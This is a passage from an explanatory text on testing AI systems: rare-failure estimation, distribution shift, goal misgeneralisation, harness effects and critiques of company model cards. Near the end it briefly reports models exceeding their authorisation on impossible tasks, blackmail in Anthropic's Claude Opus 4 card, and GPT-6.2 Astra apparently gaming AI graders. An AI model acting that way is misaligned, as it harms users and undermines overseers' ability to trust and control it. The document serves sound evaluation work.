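where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q is the unsafe version's. The unsafe version must be able to produce every answer that the original could.

Rare harmful answers matter when a model is sampled many times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Importance sampling matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The comparison left out requests for which brute force had found no harmful answers, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is when harmful answers are much rarer. The method also needs the model's weights, so most outside testers of closed models can't use it.

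A suite with a single wording of each request can miss most of the risk, because each estimate applies only to that exact wording. For one hateful request, Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful answer was 0.02%, but for the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 45%.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures in stages, using only the model's answers. For example, to estimate how often a model produces an extremely long answer, a tester could find the length that 10% of answers exceed, generate more prompts like the ones that produced those answers, find the length that 10% of the new answers exceed, and continue. Three stages reach an event with a probability of 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 answers, but the prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the team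 warns that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Another approach is to extrapolate from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, even for queries that have never produced it. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is among the queries. If the points lie close to a straight line, they extend the line to rarer queries.

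Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it falls to 2.7 and then 1.8, so the worst query in 100,000 would have a chance of about 1.7%.

The method assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that ten scores are enough to reveal the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues did not test it under distribution shift. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted risk was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse forecasts. For the single worst query, across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for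 a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful text, which takes little compute, and none went beyond a thousandfold increase in queries. The results support using the method to decide where to investigate further before release, but a forecast that may be off by a factor of ten or more is weak grounds for declaring a severe risk acceptable.

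### A plan for 2,000 runs

Suppose the clinic can do 2,000 runs, each of which a person must check. If it drew 2,000 real messages at random, about 400 would contain spelling mistakes, four would arrive while the calendar was down, and one would mention chest pain. The clinic would learn a lot about routine bookings but almost nothing about the most important failures. The following plan allocates the runs differently.

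| Scenarios | Runs | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| 200 routine messages in four versions: as written, misspelt, in Spanish, and with the calendar down | 800 | Gaps of about 7 points or more |
| 600 different messages that mention an urgent symptom in passing | 600 | A failure rate below 0.5%, if all are clean |
| 75 of the first 800 scenarios, chosen at random, four more times each | 300 | Consistency over five runs |
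| Fresh scenarios for any group that raises an alarm | 300 | Whether the alarm was real |

The three altered versions share one set of originals, which saves 400 runs compared with using separate originals for each. If the assistant's result changes on about 10% of pairs, 200 pairs give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point gap, after correction for three comparisons. Scores near 90% will be accurate to about 4 points either way. To estimate the average in real use, the clinic should weight each group by its share of real messages, not its share of the 2,000 runs.

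Urgent symptoms get 600 runs because a failure there could kill someone. Chest pain comes up in 5 of every 10,000 messages, so if the assistant fails on less than 0.5% of those, it will mishandle fewer than 2.5 chest pain messages per million messages overall. A single failure in the test would raise the upper limit on this failure rate to about 0.8%, and the clinic should investigate that failure regardless of the statistics.

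The clinic should write down how it will use the last 300 runs before it sees any results. If Spanish has the largest gap, for instance, the runs would cover 150 new Spanish pairs. The clinic should analyse these pairs separately, because it chose Spanish for its large gap in the first results.

The hardest part may be writing 600 messages that really differ. If the staff can think of only 60 urgent situations and write each in ten ways, 600 clean runs support a cautious limit of 5%, ten times the limit in the table.

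## When scores on familiar data predict scores under shift

A clinic that has to write 600 urgent messages and check 2,000 replies by hand may reasonably ask whether it could have learned the same thing from an ordinary test score. Research from 2019 to 2021 suggested that, for image classifiers, ordinary test scores often predict scores under distribution shift.

### Accuracy on the line

When Recht and colleagues tested old image classifiers on their new ImageNetV2 photographs, accuracy fell, but very regularly. In percentage points, a model's new accuracy was close to

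1.11 × (original accuracy) − 20.2.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 models under 213 test conditions. For several natural shifts, plotting the models' scores on shifted data against their scores on familiar data gave roughly a straight line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found the same pattern for later satellite images and, less precisely, for wildlife photographs from new cameras. Simple methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as neural networks. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, changed its scores but kept it on the same line.

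To fit such a line, a tester takes three steps.

1. Collect many models that learned from the same data.
2. Score each one on a familiar test and a shifted test.
3. Convert both scores to the *probit* scale and fit a straight line.

The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the curve below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Plain percentages can't follow one straight line all the way, because the line would eventually predict a score below zero. For ImageNetV2, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted 50 models and got

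probit(new) = 0.946 × probit(original) − 0.309.

The table applies both formulas to four of the models that Recht and colleagues tested.

| Model | Original test | New test | Predicted from percentages | Predicted from probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% | 43.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
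| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 72.2% |

*Effective robustness* is a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy the line predicts from its score on familiar data. ResNet-152 has a probit of 0.782 on the original test. From this, the line predicts a probit of 0.431 on the new photographs, which is an accuracy of 66.7%. The model's actual accuracy is 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 67.0 − 66.7 = 0.3 points. It did about as well on the new photographs as an ordinary model with the same original accuracy would.

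Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness because a training method can raise the shifted score just by improving the classifier overall. They fitted their lines only to models without special robustness training, then checked whether the other models scored above the lines, and most did not. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which gave one model 2.1 points of effective robustness on natural shifts, though a model trained on 300 million images had −0.2.

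Effective robustness is a poor basis for a release decision, because a model can gain it by becoming less accurate. On one test of video frames, models trained to resist crafted changes to pixels averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. Yet ResNet-50 models trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than ResNet-50 models trained without it.

The lines support using familiar scores to rank models, but a suite is still needed because each shift has its own line, and drawing it requires labelled results from that shift. Before Recht and colleagues collected their photographs, no one could have known that the drop would be 11 points rather than 2 or 30.

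Why should there be a line at all? Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In their simplified model, the examples of two classes form two clouds of points, and a shift moves the clouds' centres closer together by a factor α, spreads each cloud by a factor γ and adds a push in a random direction. For data with many dimensions, they prove that

probit(shifted) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(familiar).

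If α/γ is 0.7, a linear classifier that is right 90% of the time on familiar data will be right about 82% of the time after the shift. The proof requires the shift to be unrelated to anything the classifier has learned. If the shift affects the feature a model relies on, this relationship can fail.

### Estimating the shifted score without labels

Labels are often the expensive part of a shifted test, and Baek and colleagues found a way to do without them. Two models *agree* on an image if they give the same answer, right or wrong, so measuring agreement requires no labels. For many pairs of models, they plotted agreement on shifted data against agreement on familiar data. Whenever the same kind of plot for accuracy formed a line, the plot for agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

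A tester can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate a model's accuracy under shift from its accuracy on familiar data. On the satellite images, for example, the agreement line has a slope of 0.954 and an offset of −0.121. It predicts 54.8% accuracy under shift for a model with 60% accuracy on familiar data. The accuracy line, which requires labels, predicts 53.1%.

The method works only for neural networks, and only if the agreement scores lie close to a line. Where they did, the average error was at most 2 points. On the WILDS hospital data, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line, so a tester could have seen from the agreement scores that the method did not apply. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models.

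A shared shortcut is more dangerous, because models that rely on the same misleading cue will agree on wrong answers. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the method systematically overestimates accuracy in such cases. This risk also applies to robots. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested robot policies on tasks that need common sense, such as finding a hidden object. No policy succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task, and failures were highly correlated even between policies with quite different designs.

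### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the pixelated scores follow a normal curve, the best and worst copies would be about 11 points apart. The scores on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

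The spread in scores between copies depended on the shift. It was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness and 0.2 for ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings. But two models with equal scores under shift can still fail on different cases. On ObjectNet, two copies typically gave different answers for half of the images, compared with a quarter of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

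This result is compatible with the lines, because a line that almost perfectly fits models scoring from 35% to 83% can still be useless for choosing among copies that all score 76%.

D'Amour and colleagues call the cause *underspecification*. The training data contains several cues that predict the right answer equally well, and nothing in it favours the cue that will still work after a shift, so which one a model uses depends on chance. They found the same problem in a system that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. Ten copies, again differing only in seed, varied more in accuracy on a type of camera absent from training than on the usual test. Two of the copies gave equally reliable probabilities for their diagnoses on all four familiar cameras, but not on the new one. In the hospital data that Miller and colleagues analysed, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had accuracies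 from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one.

### When a better familiar score means a worse shifted one

Sometimes a misleading cue is the most predictive one in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin lesion classifier that relied on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. A model that used the ink would score higher than one that ignored it on familiar data, but lower on patients whom no doctor had yet examined.

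In such cases, higher scores on familiar data can go with lower scores under shift. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues took ten networks trained on the hospital data and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that did slightly better at familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. They found inverse relationships to some extent in four of five other datasets.

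Earlier studies had not reported this pattern. It disappeared from Teney and colleagues' results when they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, which suggests that earlier studies had compared too narrow a selection of models. The pattern matters because anyone who saves several versions during training and keeps the one with the best score on familiar data may discard the version that would perform best at a new hospital.

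Wrong labels can also reverse the relationship. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 satellite image classifiers on an existing dataset with an artificial link between a picture's region and its label. With clean labels, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift rose together. When they corrupted each label with a probability of one half and trained until the models fitted every wrong label, models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy under shift. When training stopped before that point, the two accuracies rose together again, though less closely.

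To fit a wrong label, a model must use details unrelated to the right answer, and those details may change under shift. More data doesn't necessarily help, because it also adds wrong labels for the model to memorise. In a simulation with noisy labels, enlarging the training set raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data. Few real datasets have labels this noisy, so the experiment is good evidence that this can happen but weaker evidence that it is common.

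### A capable agent with the wrong goal

An agent can also keep all its skill under a shift but use it for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a Procgen video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still ran and jumped competently but generally ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level.

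*Goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, can occur only if training is varied enough to teach a skill that works in new levels and some simpler goal earns the same reward in training but not afterwards. In CoinRun's training levels, "go right" and "get the coin" always led to the same place. The agent would therefore have scored very well on any number of new levels with the coin in its usual position.

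Success rates can hide the problem because an agent running to the end often touches the coin by accident. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, the agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so the higher score is only weak evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin. A tester should record where the agent goes as well as whether it succeeds, and include cases where the two possible goals lead to different places.

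A little variety in where the goal appears during training can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them in the rest of it. In a maze game, however, agents trained with cheese near one corner kept heading for that corner unless the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

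Suppose every conversation in the clinic's training data ended with a booking. The assistant might learn to make bookings rather than do what patients ask, and then skilfully find a new slot for someone who wanted to cancel. Nobody can yet predict with confidence which goal a model will learn, but *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a start by modelling which of two objects an agent will choose in a new maze, given the colours and shapes it pursued in training.

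### Current language, vision and robot models

Most of the work so far used models that are small by today's standards. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that, for newer models too, scores on familiar data separate strong models from weak ones but are unreliable for choosing among strong ones.

*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested robot policies on ordinary LIBERO tasks and on altered ones. The table gives success rates for seven policies. For five of them, the success rate on ordinary tasks is calculated from the published share of that rate that the policy kept on altered tasks.

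| Policy | Ordinary tasks | Altered images | Altered instructions | Altered actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 31.2% | 46.0% | 45.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 47.6% | 45.4% | 54.4% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 57.3% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 51.2% | 43.8% | 52.4% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.1% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 60.9% | 53.2% | 62.8% |
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 56.2% | 66.7% | 67.6% |

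UniVLA had the lowest score on ordinary tasks by a clear margin, and it also did worst with altered images and actions. But AVA-VLA and GR00T-N1.7, which tied at 95% on ordinary tasks, were 11 points apart when the instructions changed. UniVLA also beat AVA-VLA with changed instructions, although it was 16 points behind on ordinary tasks.

*MolmoSpaces* (2026) isolated the effect of wording by asking two related policies, π0 and π0.5, to pick up objects using different verbs. When the verbs were common in a dataset used to train both policies, their success rates were within 1% of each other. With rarer verbs, π0, the older policy, trailed by 14%, a weakness that was not visible in the scores on familiar phrasing.

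Scores on familiar data don't reliably show which tasks a model is likely to fail under shift. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a single policy succeeded in 97.6% of runs on one group of LIBERO tasks and 92.0% on a group of longer ones, but in about 75% of runs on altered versions of each group. The comparison is rough because the alterations were not equally hard across groups.

For models that answer questions about images, whether scores on familiar data are useful depends on the type of question. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) chose among 21 models by their error on familiar questions about whether a photograph contains some object. On new questions about random objects, the chosen model's error was on average only 1.6 points above the best model's. They then used test sets in which 80% of questions asked about something that the scene suggests but doesn't contain, such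 as a missing remote control in a living room. On two collections of photographs, the chosen model was about 13 points worse than the best. On a third it was only 2 points worse, because nearly all the models could answer those questions.

The two researchers propose measuring how much each model relies on the misleading cue and predicting its error as

familiar error + reliance × share of misleading questions.

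Reliance is the extra error a model makes when someone edits an object out of a picture but leaves the objects that usually appear with it. Suppose model A has an error of 5% on familiar data and a reliance of 30 percentage points, while model B has an error of 8% and a reliance of 10 points. If 5% of questions involve such misleading pictures, A is the better choice, with a predicted error of 6.5% against B's 8.5%. If 80% do, B is better, with a predicted error of 16% against A's 29%.

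In a preregistered test, this rule cut the selected model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% on the two difficult collections. It made no clear difference on the third, where the researchers had predicted an improvement. The rule needs at least 650 labelled examples to calibrate a program that detects misleading questions. Scoring the models directly on 650 labelled examples like those in the test did almost as well on the two difficult collections and better on the third. A tester with that many labels for a single release may as well score the models directly.

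A model's confidence cannot replace labels here. When text pasted on a photograph said that a visible object was absent, the models it fooled were still 86% confident on average, compared with 94% on clean images. Methods that selected a model by its confidence chose models that scored more than 40 points below the best model.

Measuring how a model reaches its answers may add some information about how well it will do under shift. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) scored how well each step of a model's reasoning matched what the images showed. Among models within 1% of each other in accuracy on familiar data, those with better-matched steps lost 4–7% less under shift. The study's 24 data points came from only eight models, each tested on three benchmarks, so the relationship is less certain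 than it would be with 24 separate models.

A model's score under one shift does not reliably predict its scores under others. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), two variants of the policy OpenVLA-OFT scored 93.3% and 93.6% with new backgrounds, but 56.4% and 10.4% with new camera positions. To test whether two shifted tests of a language model measure the same thing, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) proposes removing the part of each score that accuracy on familiar data predicts, then correlating what is left. Without that step, two unrelated tests could seem to measure the same thing just because better models do better on both.

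### A rule for testers

A tester may use familiar scores to rank models under a shift if all four of these conditions hold.

1. Earlier models have labelled results on the same shift, and those results lie close to a rising line.
2. The new models learned from similar data by a similar method, and their familiar scores are within the range of the earlier ones.
3. The line predicts a difference between the new models that is clearly larger than the earlier models' usual distance from it.
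4. The tester knows of no cue that is helpful in the training data and misleading under the shift.

Suppose the clinic's developer has scored eight versions of the assistant on ordinary and misspelt messages, and a line relating the two scores fits each version to within 2 points. If the line predicts that two new versions will score 82% and 90% on misspelt messages, the developer can drop the first without further tests. If it predicts 89% and 90%, the developer needs to score both on shifted scenarios from a set kept for development, so that the release suite stays unused.

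Even if all four conditions hold, the tester should not decide whether to release a version from scores on familiar data alone. The line relating those scores to scores under shift predicts only average accuracy, so a version that falls exactly on it may still miss the one message in 2,000 that mentions chest pain. For an agent, the tester should also list things that always occurred together in training, such as conversations and bookings, and write scenarios in which one occurs without the other.

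## Finding the cause of a failure and reporting it

A run of the release suite produces a list of failures, some of which may not be the model's fault. If testers pass the whole list to the developers, the developers waste effort on faulty scenarios, and the good scenarios are no longer held out. Testers can avoid both problems by following the same steps in the same order for each failure.

1. Run the scenario again several times, with the same version and settings.
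2. Check the grader, the scenario and the software around the model for faults.
3. Find the smallest change that switches the failure on or off.
4. Search for other scenarios that fail for the same reason.
5. Rate how often the failure would occur in use and how much harm it would do.
6. Choose a remedy that leaves the test usable.

### One failure at the clinic

Suppose version 2.4 of the clinic's appointment assistant handles 599 of 600 urgent messages correctly. In the remaining message, a patient asks to cancel her appointment because her chest hurts too much to drive. The assistant cancels the appointment but doesn't alert a nurse.

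The testers run the message ten more times, and the assistant fails seven times. If it had passed all ten, they still couldn't have dismissed the first failure, because a fault that appears in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten reruns.

Next, two nurses who haven't seen the grade read the conversation, and both say that the patient needed a nurse. The log shows that the tool for alerting a nurse was working. The testers also check a sample of passes, since graders can make mistakes in a model's favour. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

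To find the cause, the testers compare the message with a similar one that passes, and change one difference at a time. If there were dozens of differences, they could change half at once, then half of those. Naming a different day or urgent symptom doesn't change the result. When the patient asks to move the appointment instead of cancelling it, the assistant passes all ten runs. Seven failures against none would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. The assistant also fails when the patient writes "I won't be coming on Thursday", so the trigger is the request to cancel, not the word "cancel".

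Checking whether a change affected a failure takes few runs only if the failure is frequent. If a failure appears in 70% of runs, three clean runs after a change are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the change made a difference. If it appears in 10% of runs, the same conclusion takes 29 clean runs.

Only 3 of the suite's 600 urgent messages were cancellations, so the testers write 60 new ones. The assistant mishandles 21 of these, or 35% (95% interval 23% to 47%), but handles all 60 correctly when the patients ask to move their appointments instead. In the clinic's old messages, one urgent message in ten is a cancellation, so the assistant would mishandle about 3.5% of urgent messages in real use. The original result of one failure in 600 had given an upper limit of 0.8% on the failure rate. That limit was correct for the suite's mix of messages, but the share of cancellations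 in the suite was one-twentieth of the share in the clinic's old messages.

If the clinic receives 10,000 messages a month, about 60 a year would mention chest pain. Six of those would be cancellations, and the assistant would mishandle two. Most chest pain is not a heart attack, but this failure ranks first because a missed heart attack has the highest harm score on the clinic's scale.

The testers tell the developers only what type of failure they found and withhold the 60 new messages. Training the assistant on those messages would be the quickest fix, but nobody could then use them to test it. Anthropic similarly keeps its audits separate from the data it uses for fixes. The developers add a separate check for urgent symptoms, which runs on every message before the assistant can use the calendar. The testers then try version 2.5 on 200 fresh messages. They also try it on ordinary cancellations,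 because a check that sends everyone to a nurse would pass the first test.

The entry in the report might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | Cancels an appointment without alerting a nurse when the patient mentions an urgent symptom |
| First seen | Version 2.4, 1 of 600 urgent messages; 7 of 10 reruns |
| Extent | 21 of 60 new cancellations (95% interval 23–47%); 0 of 60 matched requests to move an appointment |
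| Severity | Highest; about two mishandled chest pain messages a year |
| Probable cause | The assistant acts on the calendar before it considers symptoms |
| Remedy | Separate symptom check on every message, from version 2.5 |
| Retest | 0 of 200 fresh cancellations failed (upper limit 1.5%); needless handovers rose from 1% to 3% |
| Not tested | Cancellations in Spanish |
| Decision | 2.4 blocked; 2.5 to go through the full release suite |

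### Finding groups of failures automatically

People can't investigate 500 failures this way, but programs can help by sorting them into groups that may share a cause. If testers have recorded properties of each scenario, such as its language and the type of request, a program can calculate the failure rate for every combination and list the worst. It would have flagged urgent cancellations only if someone had recorded which messages were cancellations and the suite had contained more than three of them.

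Other programs compare scenarios by content, so they don't need recorded properties. They look for groups of similar scenarios that often fail, and a language model or a person then describes what each group has in common. In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues tested one such method, Domino, on 1,235 cases in which they already knew where a model was weak. Domino found the weak group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A search that finds no weak group is therefore poor evidence that there is none.

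These programs can also find groups whose high failure rates are due to chance. Suppose a model fails 5% of 2,000 scenarios at random, and a program divides the scenarios into 100 groups of 20. There is about an 80% chance that at least one group will have a failure rate of 20% or more. The chance is even higher if the program uses the failures to choose the groups. And a person shown any 20 messages can usually think of something they share.

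Testers should therefore treat each group as a guess and test its description. If the program describes a group as "patients who write late at night", testers can write 40 new messages that fit the description and 40 matched ones that arrive at noon. If the model fails equally often on both sets, the group probably arose by chance or the description is wrong.

### What a report must contain

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from the university's institute for human-centred AI, proposes three questions about any claim for an AI system. What exactly is the claim, what did the test measure, and what evidence connects the two? To answer them for a held-out suite, a reader needs

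- the operating range, including what it leaves out;
- how the testers made the scenarios, who has seen them, and how many versions the developers submitted;
- the number of scenarios and runs of each kind, the number of failures, and the uncertainty;
- the worst groups and their sizes;
- the exact version of the model;
- the tools, instructions, settings and safeguards in place, and how many attempts the model had at each task;
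- changes since the last version, both in the model and in the test;
- known gaps;
- the decision taken, and the rule behind it.

### One model, two scores

The settings can matter more than the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with one setup and 70.3% with another. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%.

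The setups differ in their *harness*, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it keeps in memory. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes both. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer built to preserve the model's private reasoning and condense long conversations.

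The effect of a harness can be hard to predict, as these scores for the earlier GPT-6 Astra show.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affected the score with the Provider Adapter, but it changed the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, where a little reasoning was worse than none. The same model could score 17.5% or 99.9% depending on the setup, so a reader could not predict the score from the model's name alone.

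OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company diagnosed a failure in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 13.3% on the public games. Staff read its attempts and saw that it was working out each game afresh after every move. The official harness deleted its private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3%. This is an example of the second step of the diagnosis above, applied to a real failure. However, OpenAI changed both settings together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

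OpenAI recommends tests with the settings it uses in its own products. ARC Prize now reports both scores, because only the Standard harness compares companies on equal terms. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that harness with 81.2%, so comparing its score with Gemini's 97.5% on an adapter would wrongly rank Gemini higher. For a release decision, the relevant setup is the one customers will get.

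OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph. That score is a result of the model and the adapter together, because the adapter gave the model a better memory but no solutions. The title of The Next Web's objection, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the case. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that instruction formats, settings and the environment in which a model runs are part of what a test measures.

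### Three companies' reports

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) is a *model card*, a short public document about a model's uses, limits and test results. Its safety table shows only the changes from the earlier Gemini 3 Flash.

| Test | Change from Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|
| Safety of replies to text | −3.9% |
| Safety in several languages | −2.6% |
| Safety of replies to images | 0% |
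| Tone of refusals | +8.9% |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.8% (non-egregious) |

The first rows are presumably rates of unsafe replies, for which a fall is good, because Google writes that the new model is safer overall. But Google also describes the scores as increases or decreases "in performance", which would make −3.9% a loss. The colours in the table don't resolve this, because the card gives two different keys for them, one with blue for improvements and orange for regressions, and the other with green and yellow.

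Even when the sign of the change is clear, a reader can't tell how much the change means, because the card doesn't give the starting rate or the number of prompts. Suppose unsafe replies fell from 10% to 6.1%. With 200 prompts per model, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from about −1 to 9 points, so there might be no improvement. With 5,000 prompts per model, it would run from about 3 to 5 points.

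Google adds that people reviewed the content its graders flagged and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. Reviewing flagged replies is good practice, but this description groups the graders' mistakes with real failures that were judged less serious. The card doesn't give the number of either, or the rule for calling a failure egregious. The review also covers only flagged replies, so it can't reveal unsafe replies that the graders missed. At the clinic, such misses made up more than a third of the estimated total.

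The card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the model's training data, known limitations and safety policies, which makes it hard to see whether the new model has new weaknesses. The card's best evidence about a change in conditions is in the general results, where the model scored 77.3% on a test of finding details in texts of up to 128,000 tokens but 26.6% at a million. The size of the drop is approximate because the first figure is an average and the second is for a single length. The card does well to include results on which competitors did better, to state for several tests whether the model had tools or a single attempt, and to warn that its safety scores aren't comparable with those in earlier cards because the tests have changed.

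OpenAI's system cards are much longer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to more than 70 pages and has separate sections on how the model behaves when its search tool is broken, whether it respects warnings, and how replayed coding sessions were used to predict its misbehaviour. It gives some results for each test environment as well as in total, which helps readers find the worst groups. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log and separates the tests used to assess each level of risk from "additional informational assessments". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a higher rating for self-improvement than the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, and separating the tests lets readers see which ones the company relied on for that decision.

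Length also makes a report harder to use. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, his review of the later card, Mowshowitz (2026) says he tried to skip the many results that look as expected but have to be included in case something goes wrong. Few readers can judge what is safe to skip, so a long report should begin with what has changed and what got worse.

A company's announcement usually reaches more people than its system card but leaves out more. After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Turning an incident into a test is sensible, and mentioning the safeguards helps readers interpret the result. But the 0% is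 reported without the number of runs. No failures in 50 runs would leave an upper limit of 6% on the true rate, while none in 3,000 would leave a limit of 0.1%.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 devoted about 30 pages to alignment, including the blackmail. Its data on hacking were more limited. In one group of tests, Opus 4 solved the only easy challenge and one of three medium ones. Two successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. For another group, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 generally did better than an older model. The company's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview gives a better account of how tests are kept separate from training, and it discloses a training error that could make Anthropic's audits less reliable.

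### Do the results support the claims?

The details about the 2025 card come from *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), a critique of how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic report tests for dangerous abilities. Stein-Perlman mainly objects that the companies don't explain why their results indicate safety. For example, OpenAI's o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI still concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for high risk, without describing a result that would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro using six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

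He also argues that weak test setups make models look less capable than they are. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with a better setup, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. A poor setup makes a model look safer in tests for dangerous abilities, but more often makes it look worse in robustness tests, as in ARC-AGI-3. It can also make a model look safer in robustness tests, because an agent that can't complete its task may never reach the point where it could do damage.

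One reader replied that the argument was circular, since someone has to decide what counts as a good test. That is a fair objection to any demand for "better" tests, but it doesn't apply to the request that companies explain how they interpret results and what would change their minds. With that information, a reader who disagrees with a company's threshold can apply a different one. Stein-Perlman himself doubts that test results influence companies' decisions much.

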